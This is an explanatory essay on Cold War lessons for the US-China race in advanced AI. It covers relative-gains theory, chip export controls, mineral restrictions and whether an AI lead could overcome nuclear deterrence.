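# Cold War Lessons and the US-China Race for Advanced AI: Relative Gains, Insecurity Spirals, Preventive War and Alliances

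## The Cold War arms race and the AI rivalry it is compared with

The Cold War was the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union that ran from the late 1940s to the Soviet collapse in 1991. The two states never went to war with each other, but each built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons in case they did. Scholars trying to understand this stand-off developed much of the modern theory of rivalry between states. Politicians, historians and company executives now compare the Cold War with the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI).

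People who compare the AI rivalry to the Cold War arms race usually draw one of three lessons. The first is that rivals care who gains more, so they turn down bargains that would leave both better off. The second is that when one side arms to feel safe, it frightens the other into arming too, and fear grows on both sides. The third is that a state that is falling behind is dangerous, since it may prefer a war now to a worse position later. Each lesson grew out of particular circumstances, especially the unusual effects of nuclear weapons, and whether it holds for AI depends on how far the AI rivalry shares those circumstances.

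### The Cold War in outline

The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. By the mid-1950s both countries had the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. In October 1957 a Soviet rocket put Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The rocket worried American planners more than the satellite did, because a missile of the same type could carry a warhead to the United States. In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two governments came closer to nuclear war than at any time before or since. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles in return for an American pledge not to invade the island and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

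By about 1970 the Soviet Union had drawn roughly level with the United States in long-range missiles, and in 1972 the two sides agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed the same year, limited each side to two small sites for shooting down incoming missiles. Relations worsened again as the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, both sides put new missiles into Europe, and President Ronald Reagan announced a programme in 1983 to build a shield against nuclear attack. That November some Soviet officials seem to have feared that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for a real strike, though historians still argue about how seriously they took the idea. In 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between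 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let each side inspect the other's bases.

### Secure second strike and mutual vulnerability

A state has a secure second strike when enough of its nuclear forces would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker's cities in reply. The number of weapons that would survive matters more than the total. If a state has 1,000 warheads and an attacker can destroy 95 per cent of them on the ground, fifty remain, and no gain would justify losing fifty cities to hydrogen bombs. A state with 5,000 warheads on a few known airfields could be worse off, because one well-aimed salvo might destroy them all. The surviving weapons must also receive the order to fire and get past the attacker's defences. Both superpowers therefore spread their forces across bombers, hardened silos and submarines, and the submarines were the hardest to find.

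Two rivals are mutually vulnerable when each can destroy the other even after being struck first. In the late 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, judged that the United States had enough weapons if those that survived a Soviet attack could kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Beyond that point, extra warheads added very little. Missile defences, however, could be alarming, because a state that could strike first and then block the weakened retaliation would no longer be vulnerable. That reasoning was behind the 1972 limits on missile defence, and it is why Reagan's missile defence programme frightened Moscow.

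Mutual vulnerability had critics from the start. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, cites Henry Kissinger's 1957 objection that if using strategic nuclear weapons risks the end of everything, an enemy may not believe a threat to use them over a smaller dispute. From the early 1960s, American planners looked for options short of all-out war, a policy they called flexible response. So mutual vulnerability discouraged a deliberate attack on either side's homeland, but it did much less to settle crises like the one over Cuba.

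New technology could also undo it. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, consider what would happen if AI sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. The United States plans twelve new Columbia-class missile submarines. By the paper's arithmetic, before the last one went on its first patrol, the science of finding submarines would already be fifty years ahead of where it would otherwise be expected to be when that boat retired. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but it suggests watching whether AI could make hidden weapons findable.

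### AI, AGI, superintelligence and compute

The AI in this rivalry is mostly large models that learn from large amounts of text, images and other data, and can then write, program, do research and carry out long tasks on a computer. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time, and "advanced AI" here means frontier models and their successors. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for AGI, so experts can disagree about whether a given model qualifies. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

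The last term has recently become ambiguous in American politics. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Donald Trump renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" and urged other countries to do the same. China's foreign ministry said it respected the change but gave no sign of adopting it, according to The Jakarta Post's *Super Intelligence, anarchy, and the next Cold War* (2026). An American official who refers to a "Super Intelligence" policy therefore means a policy on any kind of AI, including chatbots.

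Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips housed by the thousand in data centres. Analysts measure it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of world AI compute at 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and the total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Compute comes up often in arguments about the rivalry, partly because it strongly affects what a lab can do and partly because chips are physical objects that outsiders can try to count, as analysts once counted missiles.

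### The two competitors in late 2026

In the United States, private companies build the frontier models, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In China, the developers are technology giants, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and younger companies, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI. Every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and the best Chinese models trail by a few months, according to Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language retelling of a *Foreign Policy* article. The Chinese companies release many of their best models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 from July 2026, as open weights, which anyone can download and run.

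The American government says openly that it wants to win the AI race. A White House framework of March 2026, quoted by Ferguson, refers to a national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance". On 13 September Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026).

China's leaders use different language. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation", not a solo by any one country, according to Financial Express' *The battle for AI hegemony*. In the state magazine Beijing Review, Liang (2026), in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, asks whether the leading technological powers can compete without letting rivalry harden into domination or permanent confrontation. The domestic programme is more concrete, with the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aiming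 for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, though Minval Politika notes that it is unclear what the percentages measure.

Declarations like these are weak evidence of what either government would do with a lead. Chinese state media do celebrate when China pulls ahead. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the news agency Xinhua wrote that it had come "out of nowhere" and left the United States following (Liu and Widder 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*).

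The material gap is easier to establish, and it is widest in chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which by Epoch's median estimate made up roughly a third of the compute in China. Neither share includes the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The US government moved to cut off that access in November 2026, in the latest of its export controls. Moonshot has warned that losing it could stretch the time between its major models from six months to more than a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent,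 Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*.

China's domestic production cannot make up the shortfall soon either. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has roughly a seventh of the rated performance.

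How large the gap in money looks depends on what one counts:

- The research firm Rhodium Group surveyed 13 listed Chinese companies and expects them to spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, double the year before. It puts China's build-out at 15 to 20 per cent of the American level, as Stan (2026) reports in *China’s AI financing gap*.
- The rating agency Moody's has almost the same Chinese figure, $140 billion, against more than $785 billion for six American companies, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*.
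- A team linked to the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, uses a wider count that includes the cost of training and running models. It arrives at $220 billion against $840 billion, or about a quarter, in The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026).

So the US outspends China by somewhere between four and seven to one. Moody's also expects Chinese spending of $165 billion and US spending of nearly $1 trillion in 2027. If that is right, the gap will grow from about $645 billion to around $800 billion in a year, even though Chinese spending will also rise.

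Chinese companies also earn little from what they build. By Rhodium's figures, revenue from their AI labs covers less than 8 per cent of this year's spending, and DeepSeek's founder has said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." Logan Wright of Rhodium thinks finance will constrain China more than the chip controls will in the long run. State money could ease that constraint. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) cites reports of a five-year, $295 billion Chinese programme for data centres and other AI infrastructure.

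China has the advantage in electricity. It uses more than twice as much as the United States, and IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that Chinese demand will grow by 5.5 per cent in 2026. American demand was 4,195 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, and the US government expects it to rise by 53 billion in 2026, according to Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus*. Because China starts from more than twice that demand, its forecast growth comes to at least 460 billion, nearly as much as all the world's data centres now consume. China needs chips to use spare power for training models, but if it solved its chip problem it could expand quickly, while American companies already have to wait for the grid. China also dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers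 need, and both countries depend on the same company in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

### How AI became a new Cold War

People were already comparing the US-China AI rivalry to the Cold War by 2018. That year the investor Kai-Fu Lee, in his book *AI Superpowers*, called the victories of Google's Go-playing program AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment" for China, and Wired ran an essay by Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer on "The AI Cold War". Days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, said that people were calling it AI's Sputnik moment, this time for the United States.

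The Sputnik version of the comparison treats AI as a space race, a matter of prestige and national effort. It is the mildest version but in one respect the most misleading, because the space race had a clear goal, landing people on the Moon, and nobody can say what the equivalent is for AI.

Others compare AI with the atomic bomb. Ferguson likens the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, with an American lead in place of the American monopoly, though he concedes that the analogy is imperfect. He uses it to argue for a new détente built on AI arms control. His evidence is Anthropic's model Mythos, which found serious flaws in widely used software and which China could not match when he wrote in June 2026. Two differences weaken the parallel. Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within six to eighteen months, whereas the atomic monopoly lasted four years. China has also had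 nuclear weapons since 1964, while the Soviet Union had none in 1946.

A third version is about systems of government. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report to the bank's clients, describes a technological race that is becoming a test of each country's governance and economic model. Al Majalla describes the world dividing into users of American and users of Chinese technology, much as it once divided into blocs. The economic background is very different, however, because the United States and the Soviet Union hardly traded with each other, while American and Chinese companies share suppliers and customers and, until recently, shared many researchers.

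Some writers would drop the comparison. The economist Diane Coyle, quoted in Al Majalla, does not think the competition has to be zero-sum. Liu and Widder, who studied how officials and internet users in both countries talked about DeepSeek, go further and argue that talk of a race helps to produce one, because it justifies spending and restrictions that people then cite as proof of the race. They are probably right about this cycle, but the data centres and export controls exist however they came about, and governments that believe they are racing will plan accordingly.

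A more awkward difference is that private companies build America's advanced AI, whereas governments owned the bombs and decided how many to build. The Jakarta Post points out that seven American technology companies are on track to spend more than $700 billion on AI this year, more than any country's military budget except America's own. Cold War theories are about states, so they are harder to apply to this rivalry.

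## Relative gains: when a good deal is refused because the rival gains more

American officials stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China, although the sales would make the American company richer. A theory from the last decade of the Cold War may help explain why. It distinguishes a state's absolute gains, measured against having no deal, from its relative gains, measured against what its rival gains. A state that cares about relative gains may refuse a deal that would leave it better off because the deal would help its rival more.

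### From anarchy to refusing a good deal

The theory starts from Kenneth Waltz's book *Theory of International Politics* (1979), whose argument has five steps:

1. No authority above states can enforce their promises or rescue a state under attack. Waltz called this condition anarchy.
2. Each state therefore has to look after its own survival.
3. Survival depends on how a state's power compares with that of other states, so a state can grow richer and less safe at the same time.
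4. No government can be sure what a friendly partner will want in twenty years.
5. A partner that gains more from a deal may later use the difference to coerce or attack.

An insecure state, Waltz concluded, has to ask "Who will gain more?" instead of asking whether both sides will gain.

Liberal scholars, above all Robert Keohane, accepted that there is no world government but still expected a good deal of cooperation. They thought the main obstacle was cheating, which they modelled with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, uses typical numbers in which each player loses 5 if both cheat and 1 if both cooperate. Over three rounds, each loses 15 or 3. If the players expect to keep meeting, and neither knows which round will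 be the last, each can threaten to punish cheating in the next round, and cooperation may hold.

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that even if inspectors could rule out cheating, a state might still walk away from a deal because its partner was gaining more. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes his key claim that states want above all "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities". Grieco called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they try not to fall behind, not that they will do anything to get ahead.

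### Putting a number on the concern

Let a be a state's own gain from a deal, b the rival's gain, and r a number from 0 to 1 for how much the state minds the rival's gain. The deal is then worth

U = a − r·b

and the state signs if U is above zero. At r = 0 the state ignores the rival's gain, and at r = 1 it minds that gain as much as a loss of its own of the same size. Take a deal worth 10 to State A and 14 to State B. A values it at 10 − 14r, so A refuses once r exceeds 10/14, or about 0.71. B values it at 14 − 10r and would sign at any r.

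If B handed over 2 of its 14, each side would gain 12 and would sign unless r were exactly 1. This is a problem for the theory, because states that can split the gains evenly have no reason to refuse a deal over a gap. Defenders reply that states often end up with unequal gains. That is most plausible where the benefit is something like know-how, which is hard to value and impossible to hand back.

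Grieco's own formula was a state's gain minus k times the gap between the two gains. It gives the same decisions, with r = k/(1 + k), so an r of 0.71 corresponds to a k of 2.5. He thought k was above zero even between allies, and higher between old enemies and on military questions. Lieshout objects that the formula leaves out what happens if the state refuses. A state that a common enemy is about to destroy will accept an ally that gains far more from the alliance, because being destroyed is worse than any gap in gains.

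### What the rival can do with its advantage

The formula does not explain why r is high or low, but Robert Powell offered an explanation in 1991. Economists assume that every firm wants profit, and they say monopolists and competitors behave differently because they face different markets. Powell treated states the same way. The states in his model want only absolute gains, and they worry about a rival's gain only because the rival might use it against them later.

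In a hypothetical example, two states share something worth 100 equally, and each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war. Each side loses 5 by fighting, whoever wins, so attacking is worth 45 on average and neither attacks. Then they sign the deal worth 10 to A and 14 to B, and B's larger share raises its chance of victory to 60 per cent. Attacking is now worth 55 to B, more than the 50 it already has, so it attacks. A can expect only 35 from the war, a loss of 15 that outweighs its 10 from the deal, so it should have refused. But if each side loses 20 by fighting, attacking is worth only 40 to B even after the deal, so B does not attack and A can sign and keep its 10.

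B could promise not to attack, but nothing would hold it to the promise. Theorists call this a commitment problem. The threat of punishment in the next round does not help either, because the deal has weakened the state that would have to punish B.

So r should be high where a rival can turn its gain into force that it can use without unbearable losses, and low elsewhere. Nuclear weapons make war between their owners so destructive that, by Powell's reasoning, the superpowers should have stopped caring much about who gained more from ordinary trade. The same would apply to the United States and China unless a lead in AI could be turned into force, which is disputed.

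*When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?* (Morrow 1997) adds that the state that gains less can also arm. If B spends a tenth of its 14 on weapons, A can match it with 1.4 and keep 8.6. If matching B's spending is enough to keep A safe, A is worse off only when B spends more than 71 per cent of its gain on weapons. This is the same threshold as before, so r can be read as the share of the rival's gain that it spends on weapons. Most Western estimates put Soviet military spending at between a tenth and a fifth of national output, so for ordinary trade r would have been far too low to stop the deal. A sale of missile parts is different because the buyer has no other use for them.

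### More than two states

Snidal, also in 1991, argued that concern about relative gains is strongest between two states and fades when there are more, because a state that slips behind one partner may be pulling ahead of everyone else. If a State C joins the example and gains nothing, and A weighs the average gain of the other two states, which is 7, then A values the deal at 10 − 7r and accepts it at any r up to 1.

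| r | Value to A, two states | Value to A, three states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6.5 |
| 0.8 | −1.2 | 4.4 |
| 1 | −4 | 3 |

The average assumes that A worries about B and C equally. If A instead gives B a weight of w and C the rest, the deal is worth 10 − 14rw, and at r = 1 A refuses once w passes 0.71. Extra states reduce A's concern about B's gains only to the extent that they are also rivals. Pulling ahead of Sweden, for example, would not have made Americans in 1955 feel better about Soviet gains.

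Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, also disputes Snidal's result, arguing that states compare percentages and that new states usually appear because an old one has broken up. If so, concern about relative gains often persists as the number of states grows. Comparing percentages matters a great deal when rivals differ in size. A gain of 10 is 1 per cent for a state that starts with 1,000, while a gain of 14 is 7 per cent for a state that starts with 200.

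### The Cold War record

In 1949 the United States and its main allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to agree on what their companies could not sell to the Soviet bloc. Its lists covered munitions, nuclear materials and industrial goods with military uses, and members could sell most other things. Powell's argument implies roughly this policy, while a government strictly following Grieco's would have blocked much more.

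The United States did at first block more. From 1962 its export law required officials to consider whether a sale would add to a communist country's economic as well as military potential, but Congress dropped the economic test in 1969. In 1972 American farmers sold the Soviet Union a large part of the wheat harvest. When President Jimmy Carter stopped most grain sales in 1980 to punish the invasion of Afghanistan, Argentina sold the Soviet Union grain instead, and Reagan lifted the embargo the next year. Refusing to sell had gained the Americans very little, as Lieshout's objection would suggest.

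The worry was well founded for civilian goods that had military uses. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba broke export rules by selling the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which can shape quieter submarine propellers. The Soviet bloc also copied what it could not buy. Its Ryad computers, introduced in the early 1970s, imitated IBM's System/360 and kept the bloc several years behind.

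Trade between rivals in other periods looks similar. *Trading with the Enemy* (Liberman 1996) examines British trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second, and concludes that relative economic gains were not very important. It also criticizes earlier studies for confusing policies that governments adopted for security with those they adopted for prosperity. But both cases involved competition among several great powers, and Snidal expects concern about relative gains to be weak under those conditions. The cases are therefore limited evidence about a contest between two powers.

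*Sleeping with the Enemy*, a statistical study of seven pairs of states since 1870, found that even war had no significant effect on trade in most cases. The book *Trade in War* explains this partly by conversion time, the time an enemy needs to turn a product into battlefield strength. States ban products that the enemy can convert quickly, unless losing the sales would do lasting damage to their own revenue. They keep trading the rest.

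The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) fit Powell's argument less well. The two sides haggled over numbers for years, although a few hundred missiles more or less should not have mattered under mutual vulnerability. The 1972 freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based long-range missiles and the United States with 1,054. American negotiators accepted the gap because their side had more bombers and led in fitting several warheads to one missile. Senator Henry Jackson objected, and Congress asked that no future treaty leave the United States with lower force levels than the Soviet Union. In 1974 the two sides agreed to a ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers each.

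Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, had asked a few months earlier, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" He had a point, but many politicians believed that a visible shortfall would cost the United States influence. So r can stay well above zero even when a rival could do almost nothing with its advantage.

### Chips

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals in chips was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". This policy is almost entirely about relative gains. The next month the administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

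The US has both tightened and loosened the controls since then. Biden's officials added restrictions in 2023 and again in December 2024. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits. It reversed that decision in July, and in August it agreed to allow sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25 per cent.

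A cut of the revenue works like the side payment of 2 in the worked example. It closes the gap only if the money adds as much to American power as the chips add to Chinese power, which is doubtful. Estimates from Epoch AI and Stanford HAI imply that Chinese companies owned about 900,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Mosher's point about percentages applies here, because selling them another 900,000 would double their stock, while the revenue would be tiny relative to the American economy.

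Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has repeatedly argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. The best argument for this view, like Lieshout's objection, depends on the alternative to a deal: if the Americans refuse to sell, Chinese customers buy from Huawei instead, and Huawei improves. Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, so for now refusal deprives China of a lot of compute. The argument will get stronger if Huawei catches up.

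A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips they don't own. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that will give companies from China and certain other countries more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems of the kind that online shops use.

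That exemption follows the same logic as CoCom's lists, since a shop's recommendations are hard to turn into usable force. General-purpose AI is harder to classify, because the same cluster of chips can train a customer-service model one month and a model that finds software flaws the next. Officials therefore cannot tell from the sale how much of the buyer's gain will go into force, and for the best chips they have mostly treated r as close to 1.

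American companies also worry that they lose by selling access to their models. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with its models, and Anthropic has since made similar accusations against several Chinese companies. If they are right, a customer who pays a few cents for an answer also gets some of the research behind it, and the seller cannot tell how uneven the exchange is. American companies also benefit from Chinese developers' open-weight models, which they can freely download and build on.

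### Minerals and mutual dependence

China has replied mainly by restricting mineral exports. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for Biden's wider chip curbs. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets. That October it added five more and, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), claimed control for the first time over products that foreign factories make with Chinese rare earths. The United States had long claimed similar control over foreign-made chips.

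After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in late October 2025, China suspended the mineral ban and the newest rare-earth controls for a year. It has now extended the mineral pause to 27 January 2027 and the rare-earth pause to 10 January 2027. The April 2025 licences and a ban on sales to American military users still apply, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry says the November chip rule violates what the two leaders agreed and has threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

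These restrictions look different from the chip controls. China stopped selling gallium to make the Americans change their policy, not because they were gaining more from the trade, and it resumed when they offered something in return. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium and earns little from it, so a ban costs China almost nothing and can hurt American chipmakers badly. American policy also involves some bargaining, since a government that wanted only to preserve its lead would not have put a price on the H200.

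The superpowers had much less to bargain with, since American trade with the Soviet Union never much exceeded 1 per cent of all American trade. The United States did rely on the Soviet Union for some materials. Around 1970 it bought much of its chrome ore there, and Lockheed built its SR-71 spy plane partly from Soviet titanium bought through intermediaries. The United States and China are far more closely tied, though less than they once were. American imports from China fell by about $130 billion in 2025, and other suppliers replaced roughly two-thirds of the loss, according to Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026). Laptops from Southeast Asia cost 20 per cent more on average than the Chinese ones they replaced. After the tariffs of 2018 and 2019, American companies took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier.

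Dependence should make refusing a deal less attractive, because refusal brings retaliation, but the size of the effect depends on who the retaliation would hurt. If refusing the earlier deal, worth 10 to A and 14 to B, starts a trade war that costs each side 5, A refuses only if r exceeds 15/19, or about 0.79. That is only slightly above the earlier threshold of 0.71, because A places some value on B's losses. If the trade war hurts only A, A signs at any r. Lopsided dependence therefore puts much more pressure on a government to accept a deal than mutual dependence does, so both governments have a reason to reduce their own dependence while preserving the other side's. China is moving its AI companies to domestic chips, and American officials are urging other countries to get their minerals from outside China.

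Domestic politics may also work against generous terms. Yeung and Quek ran a survey experiment during the US-China trade war for *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*. They found that people who expect both countries to gain from trade still want their own country to gain more.

### Whether rivals can share safety knowledge

Safety knowledge might seem to be an exception, since an accident in one country can harm the other. In 1962, for example, American officials publicly described permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt them. The locks make an unauthorised launch less likely without making the warhead more powerful.

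In the formula, knowledge that lowers a shared danger is worth the same to both sides, say 10 each. A state values sharing it at 10 − 10r, which is positive at any r below 1. Sharing becomes less attractive the more capable it also makes the rival's AI. If that added capability is worth another 4 to the rival, the gains are again 10 and 14, and the state refuses once r passes 0.71.

Sharing some AI safety work could give a lot away to a rival. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly to make AI follow human wishes, and it became one of the main techniques that made chatbots useful. A developer cannot give important work to a model it doesn't trust, so a reliable way to make models trustworthy could be more valuable to a rival than a cleverer model. Incident reports and warnings about dangerous behaviour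 give away much less. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders agreed at their earlier meetings in 2026 to improve communication on AI risks, and exchanging warnings is about the easiest form of sharing for a suspicious government to accept.

### Whether third countries dilute the concern

American officials' treatment of third countries suggests that they mind China's gains at least as much as their predecessors minded Soviet ones. On Snidal's argument they should mind them less, because many countries buy AI chips. The AI Diffusion Rule, which Biden's officials published in January 2025, would have limited chip sales to most of the world. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally withdrew it in the document that set out the November 2026 rule. That document also requires licences for advanced chips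 going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

So Washington has come to worry less about other countries' gains in general but has become stricter where those gains might reach China. In the formula, w for China is close to 1. When a Malaysian data centre rents its chips to a Chinese developer, Malaysia's gain is partly China's, so adding Malaysia to the average does not dilute the concern about relative gains.

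Third countries have more influence as alternative suppliers, as Argentina did when it sold grain to the Soviet Union during Carter's embargo. No country outside the American-led supply chain can yet replace Nvidia's chips in large numbers, so the chip controls hurt China more than the embargo hurt the Soviet Union. AI models are easier to replace, because a government that cannot get American models, or does not trust them, can download Chinese ones for free. This gives Washington a reason to keep selling to everyone except China.

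## Whether a lead in AI could be decisive against a nuclear-armed rival

American chip policy treats almost any Chinese gain in AI as a future threat. That makes sense only if China could turn better AI into force that it could use against a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. An American lead over China raises the same question. A lead large enough to overcome a nuclear-armed rival would be a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on the geopolitics of powerful AI, defines as the ability to secure preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to hold that position indefinitely. Under this definition, a state that could win a war over Taiwan but could not dictate what the rival government did at home would not have a decisive advantage. Neither would a state whose supremacy lasted eighteen months, unless it used that time to make its supremacy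 permanent.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a 2024 essay that if AI begins to improve very quickly, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", even against nuclear deterrents (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). If he is right, a government has good reason to worry about every gain its rival makes, and a state that is falling behind might reasonably consider striking first. Both arguments would be much weaker if he is wrong, because the loser of the AI race would be poorer and less influential, but nobody could conquer it.

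### Wrestling matches and auctions

In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that he is wrong. Fearon starts from Thomas Schelling's 1966 point that nuclear weapons were revolutionary less because of their power than because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A bigger army and a richer economy therefore no longer guarantee that a state can impose its will.

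His example is North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it and has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, makes the same point on the 80,000 Hours podcast, where he says the American and South Korean economies together are a thousand times the size of North Korea's. Even if AI made the American economy several times larger than China's, the gap would be far smaller than that.

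Fearon compares a war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about what is at stake can outbid a stronger opponent. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any American president cares about removing him.

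Fearon argues that no lead in AI would let one nuclear power conquer another or coerce it on matters it considers vital. His argument is much weaker for minor interests. He accepts that better AI might help a state to seize marginal territory, or help China to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

### Disarming the rival or blocking its reply

To get out of the auction, the leading state would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stop nearly all of those launched. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible.

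A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. If a rival has fifty hidden weapons and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all fifty is only 61 per cent. At 99.9 per cent for each weapon, it rises to 95 per cent, which might tempt a reckless leader. But if the planners have overestimated and the true figure is 98 per cent, it falls to 36 per cent, and they cannot rehearse the attack on the real target to find out. In practice the chances would not be independent, because one breakthrough might expose all the weapons together, or one trick that the attacker had missed might hide them all.

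So leaders would find it hard to trust even an excellent AI system. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who wrote a *Foreign Affairs* article on nuclear deterrence with Winter-Levy in 2025, asks in the 80,000 Hours interview what a president would do if a system reported with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Acting on the report would mean launching hundreds of warheads or more based on a system that nobody had been able to test for this purpose.

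Cutting the rival's communications would not remove the threat of retaliation, because the damage would probably be temporary and governments have planned for it. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead.

Fearon thinks missile defence would be even harder. The other side can add missiles, decoys and warheads that change course, and if those failed, it could look for ways to deliver a bomb without a missile. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a defence that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and could stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

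Fearon also complains that people often give a hypothetical AI whatever power their argument needs. He would rather start from what no AI could do, such as predict a coin toss that a general makes in private to choose where to attack. He accepts that an AI able to control the minds of a country's leaders would defeat its deterrent, but says the country might then have several worse problems than nuclear weapons. His complaint is fair, but it also applies to the assumption that a threatened state will always find a countermeasure in time.

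### Why more data may not find the submarines

*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) reviews a 2023 book in which Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, set out the limits of military AI. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that within the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to track and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth". That period has ended, and still no air force can do this.

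Geist gives two reasons. First, battlefield information is often wrong, sometimes because of enemy deception. To use it, a computer needs a theory about which data to ignore, and it cannot get that theory from more data that is just as unreliable. Second, the number of possible explanations grows so fast as reports come in that even a very powerful computer might not sort through them in time.

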